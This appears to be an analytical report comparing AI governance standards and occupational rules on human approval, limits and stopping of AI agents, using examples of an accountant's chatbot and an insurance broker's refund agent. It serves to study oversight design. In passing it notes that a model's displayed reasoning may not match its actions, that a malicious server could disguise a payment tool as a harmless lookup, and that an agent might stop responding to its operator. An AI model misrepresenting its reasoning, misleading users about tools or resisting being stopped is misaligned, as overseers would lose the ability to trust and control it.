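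NIST states its recommendations as outcomes, and several address co-agency more directly than any clause of ISO/IEC 42001. Under Govern 3.2, an organisation has policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities for human-AI configurations" and for oversight. At the accounting firm, this would mean writing down what the chatbot may draft, what the employee must check and who signs. Under Map 3.5, the organisation defines, assesses and documents its processes for human oversight. Assessment is important because a firm can easily document a review step that has never caught an error.

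In the NIST framework, Map 2.2 covers documentation of the system's knowledge limits and of how people may use and oversee its output. Map 3.4 concerns operators' proficiency with the system's performance and trustworthiness. This goes a little further than general competence, since an excellent accountant may not know where chatbots tend to go wrong. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. Under Measure 3.3, the people affected should have a way to report problems and appeal the system's outcomes.

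NIST has also published a crosswalk, a table that matches each outcome with passages in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The only match for Govern 3.2 outside Annex B is clause 7.2, on competence. Map 3.5 has three matches, all in Annex B. An organisation could therefore meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 without having done what these two outcomes describe. The table is not fully reliable, because its entry for Map 3.5 omits the guidance to A.9.3, which is the most useful part of the standard on oversight.

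The text of the NIST framework is more explicit about oversight than ISO/IEC 42001, but organisations declare for themselves that they follow it, and nobody certifies them. If one supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and another says it "aligns with NIST", the first supplier's claim has been checked but covers general processes, while the second's is unchecked but may be more relevant. A customer could reasonably ask the second supplier for its Map 3.5 documents.

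### Australia's more direct guidance

Australia tells organisations more plainly what to do. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* on 21 October 2025. It condenses the ten guardrails of the 2024 Voluntary AI Safety Standard into six practices and addresses developers as well as deployers. It has a short version for organisations that are new to AI governance or use AI in low-risk ways, and a longer one for specialists.

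In its sixth practice, "Maintain human control", the National AI Centre advises matching oversight to the system's autonomy and the stakes. That could mean automated monitoring where little is at stake and mandatory human review for high-stakes decisions. Organisations should build in points where a person can pause, override, roll back or shut down the system, and should train the people who oversee it to know when to intervene. They should also keep critical functions going if the AI fails, which for the accounting firm means that someone must still be able to write a report without the chatbot.

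The guidance is more specific about accountability than clause 5.3. It says a senior leader should own AI governance overall and, as a later step, the organisation should make a specific person accountable for each AI system it uses. The department's glossary, drawing on ISO, defines "accountable" as answerable within a well-defined scope and "potentially sanctionable". By that definition, a junior employee is a poor choice if her name is on the approval form but she had no say in how much time she got for the check.

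The short version shows how the way a system is deployed affects its risk. A chatbot that answers simple questions during business hours, when an employee can monitor it, is low-risk. The risk grows if the chatbot runs day and night without human oversight and takes on harder questions. The longer version, also from the National AI Centre, lists autonomy among the attributes that raise risk, and adds that the risk grows the longer it takes someone to recognise the harm after a failure. This matters for the accounting firm, where an error may surface only when the bank asks for the next year's figures.

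The longer version draws on ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework, so an organisation that uses all three won't usually get conflicting advice. The Australian text is only guidance, like Annex B, but it is probably the best place for a small firm to start because it names concrete actions and puts them in order.

### Whether good processes produce good oversight

The case for standards like ISO/IEC 42001 is that oversight often fails for ordinary organisational reasons. A reviewer may not have been told that a check is her job, or an error may recur because nobody reported it to the person who writes the procedure. Assigned roles address the first failure, and internal audit and correction address the second. According to Dhiman, the standard recognises that an organisation's structures and culture shape what its AI does. This seems right, if incomplete. A careful employee can compensate for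 a bad process for a while, but the firm then depends on her being at work.

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, argues that an organisation can comply with ISO standards and still run a system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable in its particular setting. On this view, certification establishes whether the organisation followed the right procedures, but not whether the system should run in that setting. Saparning also argues that an organisation can follow the whole NIST framework and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital, because the framework sets no thresholds.

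Suppose, for example, that the accounting firm lets the chatbot email finished reports straight to clients, with no way to recall them. Even if the firm has assigned roles, trained its staff, assessed the risk, had a manager accept it and kept all its records in order, nobody can stop a wrong report from reaching a client.

Saparning's remedy is a licence for each deployment. A system would get a score from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, control and auditability. Control here means how reliably people can override the system or shut it down. A regulator would set thresholds for the country and the field of use, and the basic rule is

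min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

where τ stands for the threshold. Because the rule looks at the lowest score, a very accurate system with an unreliable stop function would fail. (The rule only makes sense if a high score for risk means that the risk is low.) For a hospital this has obvious appeal. For thirty accountants and a chatbot it looks heavy, and the scheme depends on tests that can put a trustworthy number on something like alignment.

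A defender of ISO/IEC 42001 can reply that the standard covers more than procedures. Its risk and impact assessments concern particular systems in particular settings. Clause 8.3 requires the organisation to verify that its risk treatment is effective, and the definition of "performance" includes the results of using AI as well as how the management system runs. The guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition mentions testing AI systems by deliberately introducing erroneous data to see how performance suffers. The accounting firm could test its reviewers in a similar way, by planting wrong figures in drafts and counting how many they catch. If they caught six out of twenty, the firm would have evidence that its control doesn't work and would have to consider changing it.

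The reply rebuts the claim that the standard ignores results, but it is weaker on who decides which results count. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that an organisation must monitor and measure how its management system performs but can choose what to measure. The firm could count planted errors, or count signatures on approval forms and report 100% every month. An auditor might object to the signatures, since clause 9.1 calls for methods that give valid results. But the firm can answer that it set out to measure whether reviews took place, and that the count is valid for that purpose. A client who sees only the certificate can't tell which measure the firm chose.

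## Approval, limits and stopping in standards for AI agents

Suppose the insurance broker also lets its agent pay refunds to clients who cancel a policy early. A wrong refund is harder to correct than a wrong letter, and the agent can pay it outside working hours. Standards written for agents address this more directly than ISO/IEC 42001 does. Their firmest provisions concern what the agent is able to do, while a person's approval of each payment is usually only recommended or optional.

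### Three kinds of measure

Approval puts a person in the loop. The agent prepares a refund of £140, and no money moves until an employee presses "pay".

A limit is a rule that someone sets in advance and software enforces. The broker could give the agent a tool that refunds the card a client paid with, give it no tool for paying any other account, and cap each refund at £200. The agent could then issue refunds within those limits without anyone reviewing each one.

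Stopping means halting an agent while it is working, or taking away its access. An employee can end a run in which an agent issues forty refunds in ten minutes, but only after she notices the refunds or a monitoring program flags them.

Approval, limits and stopping fail in different ways. An approver may not read what she approves, a limit on refunds does not prevent a mistaken refund below it, and stopping an agent does not reverse payments it has already made. Approval also takes staff time for every action, whereas a limit takes work mainly when someone sets it. Firms can combine the two, for example by letting an agent issue refunds of up to £200 alone and requiring an employee to approve larger ones.

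The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American firm that develops the AIUC-1 standard for agents, calls the whole arrangement an "operating envelope". AIUC defines the term in *Response to Consultation*, its July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system. The envelope covers the tasks, tools, limits, approval requirements and escalation rules within which an organisation has approved a system to operate. The idea is useful because a firm can write its envelope down and compare it with what the agent did, which is easier than judging in general whether the agent behaved well.

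### How AIUC-1 separates mandatory from optional

AIUC-1 covers a particular agent system, including its tools and permissions, rather than the firm's general management. Outside auditors check the controls and AIUC issues the certificate. In October 2026 the AICPA, an American accountants' body, partnered with AIUC on an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

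The standard consists of requirements and the controls that put them into practice, and both include optional items. D003, "Restrict unsafe tool calls", is an example of a requirement. Some requirements are optional, so a firm can get a certificate without selecting them. AIUC sorts the controls under each requirement into "shoulds" and "mays". myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a third-party listing of one requirement, labels the "should" items core and the "may" items supplemental.

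AIUC-1 uses "should" to mark the controls that a firm normally needs in order to meet a requirement, unlike ISO standards. AIUC keeps the authoritative designations in a public registry, and which requirements apply also depends on what the agent can do and where the firm uses it. In its submission, AIUC calls several requirements optional, including C007 and C009, but does not call A003, B006 or D003 optional, so those three appear to be mandatory for the agents they apply to.

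The following table sorts the relevant controls in the release of 15 July 2026.

| Measure | Control | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Restrict the agent's data access to what the task needs (A003) | Core |
| Limit | Restrict the agent to authorised services and raise an alert if it oversteps (B006) | Core |
| Limit | Authorise and validate tool calls (D003.1) | Core |
| Limit | Enforce rate limits and transaction caps (D003.2) | Core |
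| Limit | Add safeguards such as sandboxes or policy checks before a call runs (B006) | Supplemental |
| Approval | Require a person's approval for sensitive tool operations (D003.4) | Supplemental |
| Approval | Set escalation and approval procedures for high-risk content (C005.2) | Supplemental |
| Approval | Flag high-risk outputs for human review (C007) | Optional requirement |
| Stopping | Let users pause, stop or redirect the system (C009) | Optional requirement |
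| Record | Track all tool calls (D003.3) | Core |
| Record | Log the full chain of actions, including approvals (E015.2) | Supplemental |

Most of the limits are core controls, but nothing in the table requires a firm to have a person approve an action. Because E015.2 is supplemental, a firm that does use approvals could meet the core controls without logging who gave them, although its record of tool calls would still show what the agent did.

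C007 is weaker than its title suggests. A firm that selects it has to define high-risk outputs and set up software to detect them. But the myctrl.tools listing classes the workflow for human review of flagged outputs as supplemental, including assigning reviewers, tracking how long they take and recording their decisions. The broker could therefore select C007 and flag every refund to a client with an open complaint without assigning anyone to review the flags.

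C009 sets more substantial requirements once a firm selects it. Its core controls cover ways for users to pause, stop or redirect the system and to report problems. These must also work for people with disabilities, for example through a keyboard or a screen reader. The "user" could be the broker's employee or a client chatting with the agent, and a stop button for one may not help the other. For example, a client is unlikely to notice that the agent is overpaying someone else.

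A certified firm that leaves out C009 should still have thought about how to contain a failure, because AIUC-1 also requires failure plans for security breaches, harmful outputs and costly factual errors (E001 to E003). A plan names the staff responsible and the immediate steps they would take. AIUC's examples of such steps include "system freeze capabilities", but firms aren't obliged to adopt them, and a freeze in an incident plan usually comes after the harm.

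### People approve the agent, not each action

AIUC-1 does put people in charge of some approvals, but at a different point. Under C002, a designated person signs off the system after tests and a risk assessment, before deployment. Under E004, the firm lists the changes that need formal approval and assigns an accountable lead for each. AIUC's examples include choosing another model, materially rewriting the agent's standing instructions, adding or removing a guardrail, and making a change that raises or lowers the agent's test performance by 10%.

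At the broker, a manager has to approve the sentence in the agent's instructions that tells it when a client is owed money, but nobody has to approve the £140 refund. This is defensible because one bad sentence could cause a thousand bad refunds, and a manager can study one sentence properly. It works less well when the instructions are fine but the agent misreads a client's file.

AIUC evidently expects certified agents to act without waiting for approval. E016, on disclosure, includes a core control for telling people when autonomous agents are performing actions, and one of AIUC's examples is an agent executing tasks without human oversight.

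An agent can also gain permissions when another agent delegates work to it. Suppose the refund agent passes the calculation to a second agent, which the broker set up to prepare quotations. If the second agent automatically gets all the first one's permissions, it can pay money out, though no one at the broker decided that it should. Under a supplemental control of A003, AIUC-1 gives as examples permissions that last only for a particular subtask and a bar on silently inheriting a parent agent's elevated permissions. The core control still calls for limits on data access, and B006 for limits on actions, so an auditor could object to the inherited permissions. But the firm must work out for itself how its limits carry over from one agent to the next.

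### The unauthorised refund

AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The objective is for the agent to use only approved tools, within the authority and transaction limits the firm has assigned it. As evidence, AIUC lists the configuration that authorises and validates tool calls (D003.1), the rate or transaction limits (D003.2) and the records of calls (D003.3). It lists human approval (D003.4) only "where selected as a supplemental control".

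AIUC doesn't give figures. Suppose the broker caps each refund at £200, allows twenty a day and requires no human approval.

| The agent's attempt | What happens |
|---|---|
| It tries to pay a new bank account, for which it has no approved tool | D003.1 blocks the call |
| It tries to refund £900 | The cap under D003.2 blocks the call |
| It tries to make sixty refunds of £150 in a day | The rate limit under D003.2 blocks the last forty |
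| It refunds £150 to a client who never cancelled | The payment goes through unless the validation under D003.1 checks it against the cancellation records |

D003.1 and D003.2 would therefore stop most of what people ordinarily call unauthorised refunds, without any human reviewer. The records under D003.3 would not stop any of them, but they would help the broker find the mistake and claim the money back.

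The last row is difficult because AIUC-1 mentions validating parameters before execution only as an example of how to meet D003.1, and a validator can check many different things. A simple one confirms that the amount is a positive number below £200 and that the client exists. A better one looks up whether this client cancelled this policy and what the unused months are worth. Both count as validation, so an auditor who wanted to know how well the broker was protected would have to read the rule itself.

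AIUC's submission proposes a scheme for classifying AI incidents that distinguishes unauthorised actions from erroneous ones. Under this scheme, the £900 refund is unauthorised, while the £150 refund is authorised but erroneous. No limit on tools or amounts will detect that error, but an employee with the client's file open might, which is the best argument for D003.4.

Limits do put a ceiling on the damage. If every permitted refund were wrong, the broker could lose at most

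cap per refund × refunds per day × days until someone notices

If an agent can issue twenty refunds a day of up to £200 each, and nobody looks at the bank statement for three days, it could pay out up to £12,000 in mistaken refunds before anyone notices. Checking the day's payments each evening lowers that maximum to £4,000 and takes less work than approving every refund. AIUC suggests that financial institutions monitor similar quantities: the maximum value and speed of the transactions within an agent's authority, and the time needed to detect, contain or reverse a mistake.

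It also shows how much a small change to the settings can matter. If a manager raised the cap to £2,000 because clients with expensive policies had complained, the three-day ceiling would rise to £120,000. AIUC's submission lists changes to transaction authority and approval thresholds among the events that should trigger a fresh assessment of the affected controls. That seems right, though a busy manager may not think of editing a number in a settings menu as changing the system.

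AIUC-1 also calls for outside testing. Under D004, independent assessors test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. In the refund example, they attempt unauthorised actions, access to restricted data and decisions outside the agent's intended scope. Such tests are good at finding a cap that doesn't work, but they would find the £150 mistake only if a tester thought to include a client who had asked for a refund and wasn't owed one. The institution then uses the report of the findings and remaining risk to decide whether it can accept that risk. AIUC states explicitly that neither the assessor nor the tool's supplier makes this decision.

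### The Financial Stability Board's draft

AIUC's submission responds to a consultation report that the FSB published on 10 June 2026, with draft "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. AIUC supports the draft and says it already contains substantial guidance on agents, including access no wider than the task needs, controls on transactions, boundaries for human approval, kill switches, and monitoring of individual actions. AIUC describes the draft as a menu of practices for many countries and kinds of technology. On that description, the FSB recommends that institutions consider where a person has to approve an action, but leaves the decision to them.

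AIUC wants the FSB to gather these scattered provisions into a short profile for agents, and proposes eight outcomes for it. One is that actions with material financial, legal or customer consequences should have preventive and detective controls that suit the risk. These may include prior human approval, approval by two people, limits on rate or value, or automated monitoring. Approval is also one option among several in AIUC-1.

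For another of the eight outcomes, AIUC recommends that staff be able to pause or constrain the agent, revoke its access or put it into a safe state, and that the institution test whether this works. But the closest requirement in AIUC-1, C009, is optional. The difference may be deliberate, since the FSB's practices are for banks and insurers, while AIUC-1 has to suit an agent that answers questions about opening hours. But a retailer's refund agent also moves money and could be certified without C009. A buyer who wants a tested stop function should ask whether the supplier selected that requirement.

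The submission is also relevant to what an approver should see. The FSB draft refers in several places to recording an agent's reasoning, including at each decision it makes on its own. AIUC objects that these records can give false assurance and points out that, according to one of the draft's own annexes, the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. AIUC wants institutions to rely on records of what happened, such as the documents the agent retrieved, the tools it called and the parameters it used, its permissions for those actions, and any approvals or overrides. A summary written by the model could supplement these records as an unverified explanation.

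If the employee deciding on a refund sees only the agent's statement that the client cancelled on 3 May and is owed £140, she can judge only whether it is plausible, which it almost always will be. To check whether it is true, she needs to see the cancellation form and the policy's price.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body for cloud security, publishes a much longer list of 247 controls in version 1.1 of its AI Controls Matrix. It offers them as practical guidance for organisations that want certification to ISO/IEC 42001 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). By the Alliance's own mapping, the matrix fully covers 59% of that standard and entirely omits only 2%.

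The matrix gives a short specification for each control, followed by guidance on how to implement it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) is written for companies that build applications on AI models. Its specification for GRC-15 calls for processes and technical measures "to ensure human oversight and control of the AI system", which is more explicit than the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. But the specification ties this oversight to regulatory requirements and the organisation's own risk management, so where no regulation applies, the organisation largely decides how much oversight to provide.

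The Cloud Security Alliance addresses approval one level down, in the guidance to GRC-15. It recommends checkpoints at which a person reviews and approves high-impact decisions, outputs or changes before release. It also recommends that application providers offer an interface for this, log every override with a justification, and let reviewers halt a process when they detect a risk further along. The guidance on staff screening is more specific and requires a qualified reviewer to validate the results of an AI background check before the company hires anyone or makes an adverse employment decision. This is probably because a wrong result affects an identifiable person who may never learn why she didn't get the job.

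The specifications themselves include limits on agents. IAM-18 restricts an agent to the tools it needs for the activity at hand, and AIS-13 calls for tools and plugins to run in isolated environments, so that a faulty plugin can't reach critical systems. The full specification of AIS-11 is "Establish security boundaries for agents", which would be hard to audit against on its own. The guidance adds details such as role-based access, the same rules in test and live systems, and penetration tests of the boundaries.

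IAM-17, a control in the matrix, allows only authorised people to modify what an AI system has produced, and its guidance adds that whoever makes a change should not also authorise or review it. If the broker's employee corrects a refund from £140 to £190, a colleague would have to review the correction, even though the agent's own figure might have gone out unchecked. The rule is reasonable because an employee can commit fraud and blame the agent. But it could make overriding the agent more work than accepting its answer, which would discourage reviewers from intervening when the firm wants them to.

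NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative is at an earlier stage than any of these, since it opened with calls for comment, which a firm can't conform to. But one of its subjects, how agents prove their authority, is well chosen. A bank that receives a payment instruction from the broker's agent needs to know whether the broker authorized the agent to send it, whatever the broker's internal approval rules are.

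### Refusing a tool call under the Model Context Protocol

The standards above cover what organisations should set up. The Model Context Protocol works at a lower level, where the agent's request reaches the program that carries it out. Its current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* still described it as the latest in September.

In the protocol's terms, the host is the application the employee uses, a client is the part of the host that makes connections, and a server is the outside service, such as a payment system. The client requests a list of the server's tools. The model picks one, say "refund", with an amount and a policy number. The client sends the call to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. A person who wants to refuse the refund must do so after the model picks the tool and before the client sends the call,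 so she depends on whoever built the application to give her that chance.

*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, recommends that there always be "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. Because these are all "SHOULD" provisions, and the protocol mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools, an application can comply without ever asking a user for confirmation.

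The ability to deny a call is also weaker than a requirement to approve it. An application could show "Refunding £140" next to a "cancel" button for five seconds and then proceed, so the employee could deny the refund only if she was looking. She would then be "on the loop", although the specification uses the phrase "in the loop".

The rules for servers are stricter. A server "MUST" validate the inputs to its tools, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitize its outputs. As in AIUC-1, the limits are mandatory but a human decision is only recommended.

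A draft overview on the official Model Context Protocol site seems to contradict this with the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But under the specification's conventions "must" is binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. A lawyer could therefore fairly argue that the sentence isn't a requirement, though a developer reading quickly would take it for one. According to the overview, the protocol can't itself enforce its principles on consent and safety, and it is up to developers to build the consent screens.

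Every request must include the protocol version, the client program's identity and a list of the client's capabilities, but none of these fields records whether a person agreed to the request. When a call for a £140 refund arrives, the payment system can't determine from these fields whether an employee pressed "pay" or the agent acted alone.

A server can respond to a call by requesting further input from the user, such as an account name, and complete the action only when the client resends the call with that input. A payment service could presumably use this to ask the user, "Do you confirm this refund?" But the answer comes back through the client, and a badly built client could fill in "yes" itself. Proving that the user approved would require something only the user can produce, such as a signature from their own device.

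The confirmation window can also mislead the user, because the server supplies the descriptions of its own tools. A malicious server could describe a payment tool as a harmless lookup. The specification requires clients to treat a server's notes on how a tool behaves as untrusted unless the server is trusted. It also recommends showing the user the actual inputs before the call goes out. An employee who sees the amount and the card number is more likely to notice a problem than one who sees only the tool's description.

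The protocol helps more with limits and stopping. A server can show different tools to different callers depending on their permissions, so it can hide the refund tool from the broker's quotation agent. The July version also removed protocol-level sessions, and each request is now independent, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on the release. The caller presents its credentials with each request. If the broker revokes the agent's credentials, a server that checks them properly will refuse the next call, even if the agent has stopped responding to its operator. Revoking credentials does not reverse refunds that have already gone through.

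### Whether approval should be mandatory

Standards writers have good reasons to prefer limits. AIUC-1 and the Model Context Protocol have to serve agents that book meeting rooms as well as agents that pay out money, and requiring approval for every action would make many of these agents pointless. An auditor can test a £200 cap in a minute by attempting a £201 refund. To test an approval step, she would have to find out whether the approver was paying attention, and people who approve hundreds of requests tend to stop reading them. A mandatory approval that nobody takes seriously could be worse than none, because the firm might loosen its limits, believing that someone is checking.

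These are reasons not to require approval everywhere, but they count much less against requiring it for a few actions that are serious, hard to reverse and beyond what a rule can judge. AIUC already varies its requirements according to what an agent can do. It could make D003.4 mandatory for agents that move money above some amount and leave it supplemental for the one that books meeting rooms. The broker might then have three refunds a day to approve instead of two hundred, few enough for an employee to read each file.

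Someone would still have to choose the amount. AIUC advises the FSB against setting universal numerical thresholds, and a single figure would suit neither a small broker nor a large bank. But if each firm sets its own threshold, a firm that wants to avoid approvals can set it high enough never to need one. A standard could counter this by requiring the firm to disclose its threshold to customers, or by tying the threshold to something outside the firm's control, such as the largest sum it could recover from a client who refuses to repay it.

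Where staffing an approval step is impractical, a delay may catch many of the same mistakes. If the agent schedules each refund for the following afternoon and notifies the client at once, the employee has a morning to check the list and cancel mistakes. The client waits a day for the money, which is seldom a hardship for an insurance refund. A delay is simple to audit, and it makes the power to stop more useful because the refunds have not yet been paid.

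## Responsibility, competence and disclosure in occupational standards

The broker's employee can press "pay" without knowing how to calculate a refund, and the client may never learn that an agent proposed the amount. Standards for agents do little about either problem because they concern the system, but some occupations have rules for the person who uses it. Translators, programmers, hospitals and researchers have each had to decide what people who produce work with AI owe to others.

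### Three separate duties

Responsibility for the work means a named person or organisation has to explain it, correct it and accept the consequences if it is wrong. Competence to check it means knowing enough to notice an error. Disclosure means telling the people who receive the work that AI helped produce it.

Suppose a hospital hires a company to translate a patient leaflet into Spanish, and the company's software leaves "once" unchanged in "take once daily". In Spanish, "once" means eleven. If the company has accepted liability in its contract, it is responsible for the leaflet, but patients could still read that they should take eleven tablets. A competent translator who compares the two texts will probably catch the mistake. If the leaflet has a "machine translated" footer, patients will know to be careful, but they won't know which word is wrong.

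Rules often impose one of these duties without the others. The Linux kernel project holds a human responsible for every contribution but no longer requires labels on those written with AI's help. The marks in IEEE 3152 would label a communication without showing whether anyone competent had read it. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, the rules of the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, reports that the ACM, a computing association, chose to set expectations for responsible AI use in its authorship policy instead of expecting authors to disclose every use.

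Disclosure is usually the cheapest of the three. A company can add a footer to every leaflet in an afternoon, while hiring someone who can check the leaflets costs money every week. When a company advertises its openness about using AI, it is worth asking what else it does.

### Translation and ISO 18587

Translators were correcting the output of translation software, a task called post-editing, long before chatbots. ISO 18587, *Translation services — Post-editing of machine translation output* (2017), sets requirements for full, human post-editing and for the competence of post-editors.

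The post-editor reads the software's output and decides whether it needs rewording. She uses the original text to understand and correct the translation, then either builds the final version from the software's wording or translates the passage afresh. Comparing the two texts is the essential step. If the software translates "Take once a day" as "Tome once al día" ("Take eleven a day"), a reviewer who reads only the Spanish may miss the error because the sentence is grammatical.

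Full post-editing aims at quality comparable to a human translation, while light post-editing aims only at a text that people can understand. The contents list of ISO's *Translation services. Post-editing of machine translation output* (2017) shows light post-editing in an informative annex. A client who buys a light edit, even from a certified company, therefore doesn't get the work that the standard requires.

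The standard is unusually concrete about qualifications. The translation company needs documented evidence that the post-editor meets one of three criteria:

- a degree in translation or languages that included substantial translation training
- a degree in another subject and two years' full-time experience of translating or post-editing
- five years' full-time experience of translating or post-editing

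This is much more specific than the competence clause of ISO/IEC 42001, which lets the organisation decide what its people need to know. But the criteria are about a person's history, so a language graduate could qualify without ever having post-edited anything. The annex on training post-editors is only informative.

ISO 18587, which covers the post-editing of machine translation, is mainly a competence standard. An independent certification body audits a translation company's post-editing service, and the certificate covers the company rather than individual leaflets. An auditor can check the post-editors' degrees quickly, but would need a second translator to find out whether a patient leaflet is translated correctly. No clause or annex is devoted to telling patients that software produced the first draft.

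The 2017 edition, the first, is still current, though ISO has marked it for revision. DIN's *Translation services* lists the draft of a new edition, ISO/DIS 18587:2026, which covers "non-human translation output" in general. The 2017 edition applies only to content from machine translation systems, and a company could dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot is one. The new wording should settle that. According to ATC, the British association of translation companies, the revision will keep the standard's foundation and reinforce that only qualified post-editors should do this work. ATC's members sell that work, so they have a commercial interest in saying so, but the leaflet suggests that they are right.

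### Who may sign off code in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of the Linux operating system. Thousands of people send it changes, called patches, and maintainers decide which to accept. Each patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line. By adding it, the sender certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

The Linux kernel's rules on AI began with a meeting of its maintainers in late 2025. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written rules came out with Linux 7.0.

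Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent "MUST NOT" add a Signed-off-by line, because only humans can legally certify the origin of the code. The human submitter has to review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. When an assistant finds a bug and writes a fix, it must leave the fix with the person for review and never send anything itself. The kernel's rules therefore require a human in the loop for every such submission, whereas the Model Context Protocol only recommends one for tool calls.

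The Linux kernel documentation also has a competence rule of sorts in its separate guidelines on tool-generated content, which tell contributors to understand their entire submission and be ready to respond to review comments. The kernel has no equivalent of ISO 18587's criteria for degrees and years of experience. Instead, a maintainer can ask why a line is there, and a contributor who doesn't know will soon struggle in review. This tests competence better than a diploma does, but it takes up the maintainer's time.

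### How the label on AI-assisted code failed

The disclosure rule was less successful. The original rules had contributors add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and model version. In July 2026, the kernel developer Brauner (2026) proposed in *coding-assistants* that the tag be shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM", arguing that naming models gave proprietary companies free advertising and added little useful information. The maintainers took up the change, but on 8 October, at their summit in Prague, they decided to drop the tag altogether (Slashdot, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It*, 2026). By early November, the published rules no longer included the section on it.

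The reason was that few people used the tag. According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), about 10% of the 18,533 commits (recorded changes) in the release candidates of Linux 7.3 carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much more widespread. Some contributors hadn't heard of the requirement and others left the tag out on purpose. A maintainer therefore couldn't tell from a missing tag whether AI had been used. The tagging rule might even have been worse than no rule if she read untagged patches less carefully.

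The developer Laurent Pinchart disagreed with dropping it, arguing that clear expectations about AI are still necessary even if some contributors ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, responded by rejecting the whole idea of restricting tools. He suggested sarcastically that the project should also ban compilers, so that developers could prove they understood their programs by writing in assembly code. He thinks what matters is whether people understand what they are doing.

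Torvalds is right that a tag doesn't measure competence, but the maintainers introduced it to help them decide how to review a patch, and for that it only had to be accurate. Pinchart's point is also reasonable for most rules, which still work when some people break them. A label is different because its value to the reader depends on how many people comply.

The guidelines on tool-generated content still ask contributors to be transparent about where their content came from, so the headlines about undeclared AI code overstate what happened. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, but would like that information in the cover letter, the message that accompanies a patch series. A reviewer will see it there, but someone tracing a serious defect three years later may not, because the cover letter isn't part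 of the permanent change record. LPAR objects to this, and adds that the US Copyright Office requires applicants to identify AI-generated material, so losing track of it could weaken the kernel's licence. The law on that is unsettled, but the example shows that disclosure can have uses beyond warning a reader.

The kernel's procedure for bug fixes requires a more useful kind of disclosure. If the assistant couldn't build or test a fix, or couldn't reproduce the bug, the submission must state this explicitly. A maintainer who reads that a fix wasn't tested knows what to do next, which she wouldn't if she read only that an LLM had helped.

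A patch series that Torvalds himself posted in October shows that a developer can meet two of the three duties, disclosure and competence, and still miss an error. He disclosed that Anthropic's Claude Code had written the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Few people are more competent to check kernel code. Reviewers nevertheless found a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, and he handed further development to another developer.

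QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, uses the same Developer Certificate of Origin but drew the opposite conclusion from it. In June 2025 the project adopted a policy of declining contributions it believed included AI-generated content, because the copyright status of such content was too unclear for anyone to certify. On this view, a human can't take full responsibility just by signing, because she would be certifying something she doesn't know. Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed AI contributions.

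Like the tag rule, a ban relies on contributors to be honest about AI use that reviewers can't reliably detect. The problem may be worse under a ban, because admitting that AI helped means losing the contribution, which it didn't under the tag rule.

### Health care certifies the hospital

In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025) describes its seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency towards patients, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training.

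All three duties are in that list, but they fall on the hospital. Suppose software marks a chest X-ray as normal and a doctor agrees. Under the guidance, the hospital should have made people responsible for governing the software, trained the doctor to use it, and set up a way to tell patients about it. Duane Morris, a law firm, stresses that people with technical experience should fill the key roles. This is sensible because a committee of senior doctors may not know why a program that worked well at one hospital is failing at theirs.

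The National Law Review expected the guidance to shape future accreditation and certification. Soon afterwards, in June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, open to hospitals and health systems in the United States, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The week before, CHAI released governance playbooks that turn the guidance into practical steps for hospitals seeking the certificate, on subjects such as oversight committees, impact assessments and outside vendors.

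The programme assesses whether an organisation has sound governance and practices. It doesn't evaluate or certify individual AI products or appropriate uses of them, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman points out. A patient at a certified hospital can't infer that the X-ray software is accurate, or that her doctor looked at the image before agreeing with the software. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation, but it seems more likely to mislead here because patients are used to thinking that a hospital's certificates are about their care.

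More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, according to the Joint Commission's launch statement, reproduced in 24x7. Some presumably use chatbots that their hospital didn't buy. A governance committee can review X-ray software before the hospital installs it, but it will find out about a doctor's own chatbot only if the doctor mentions it.

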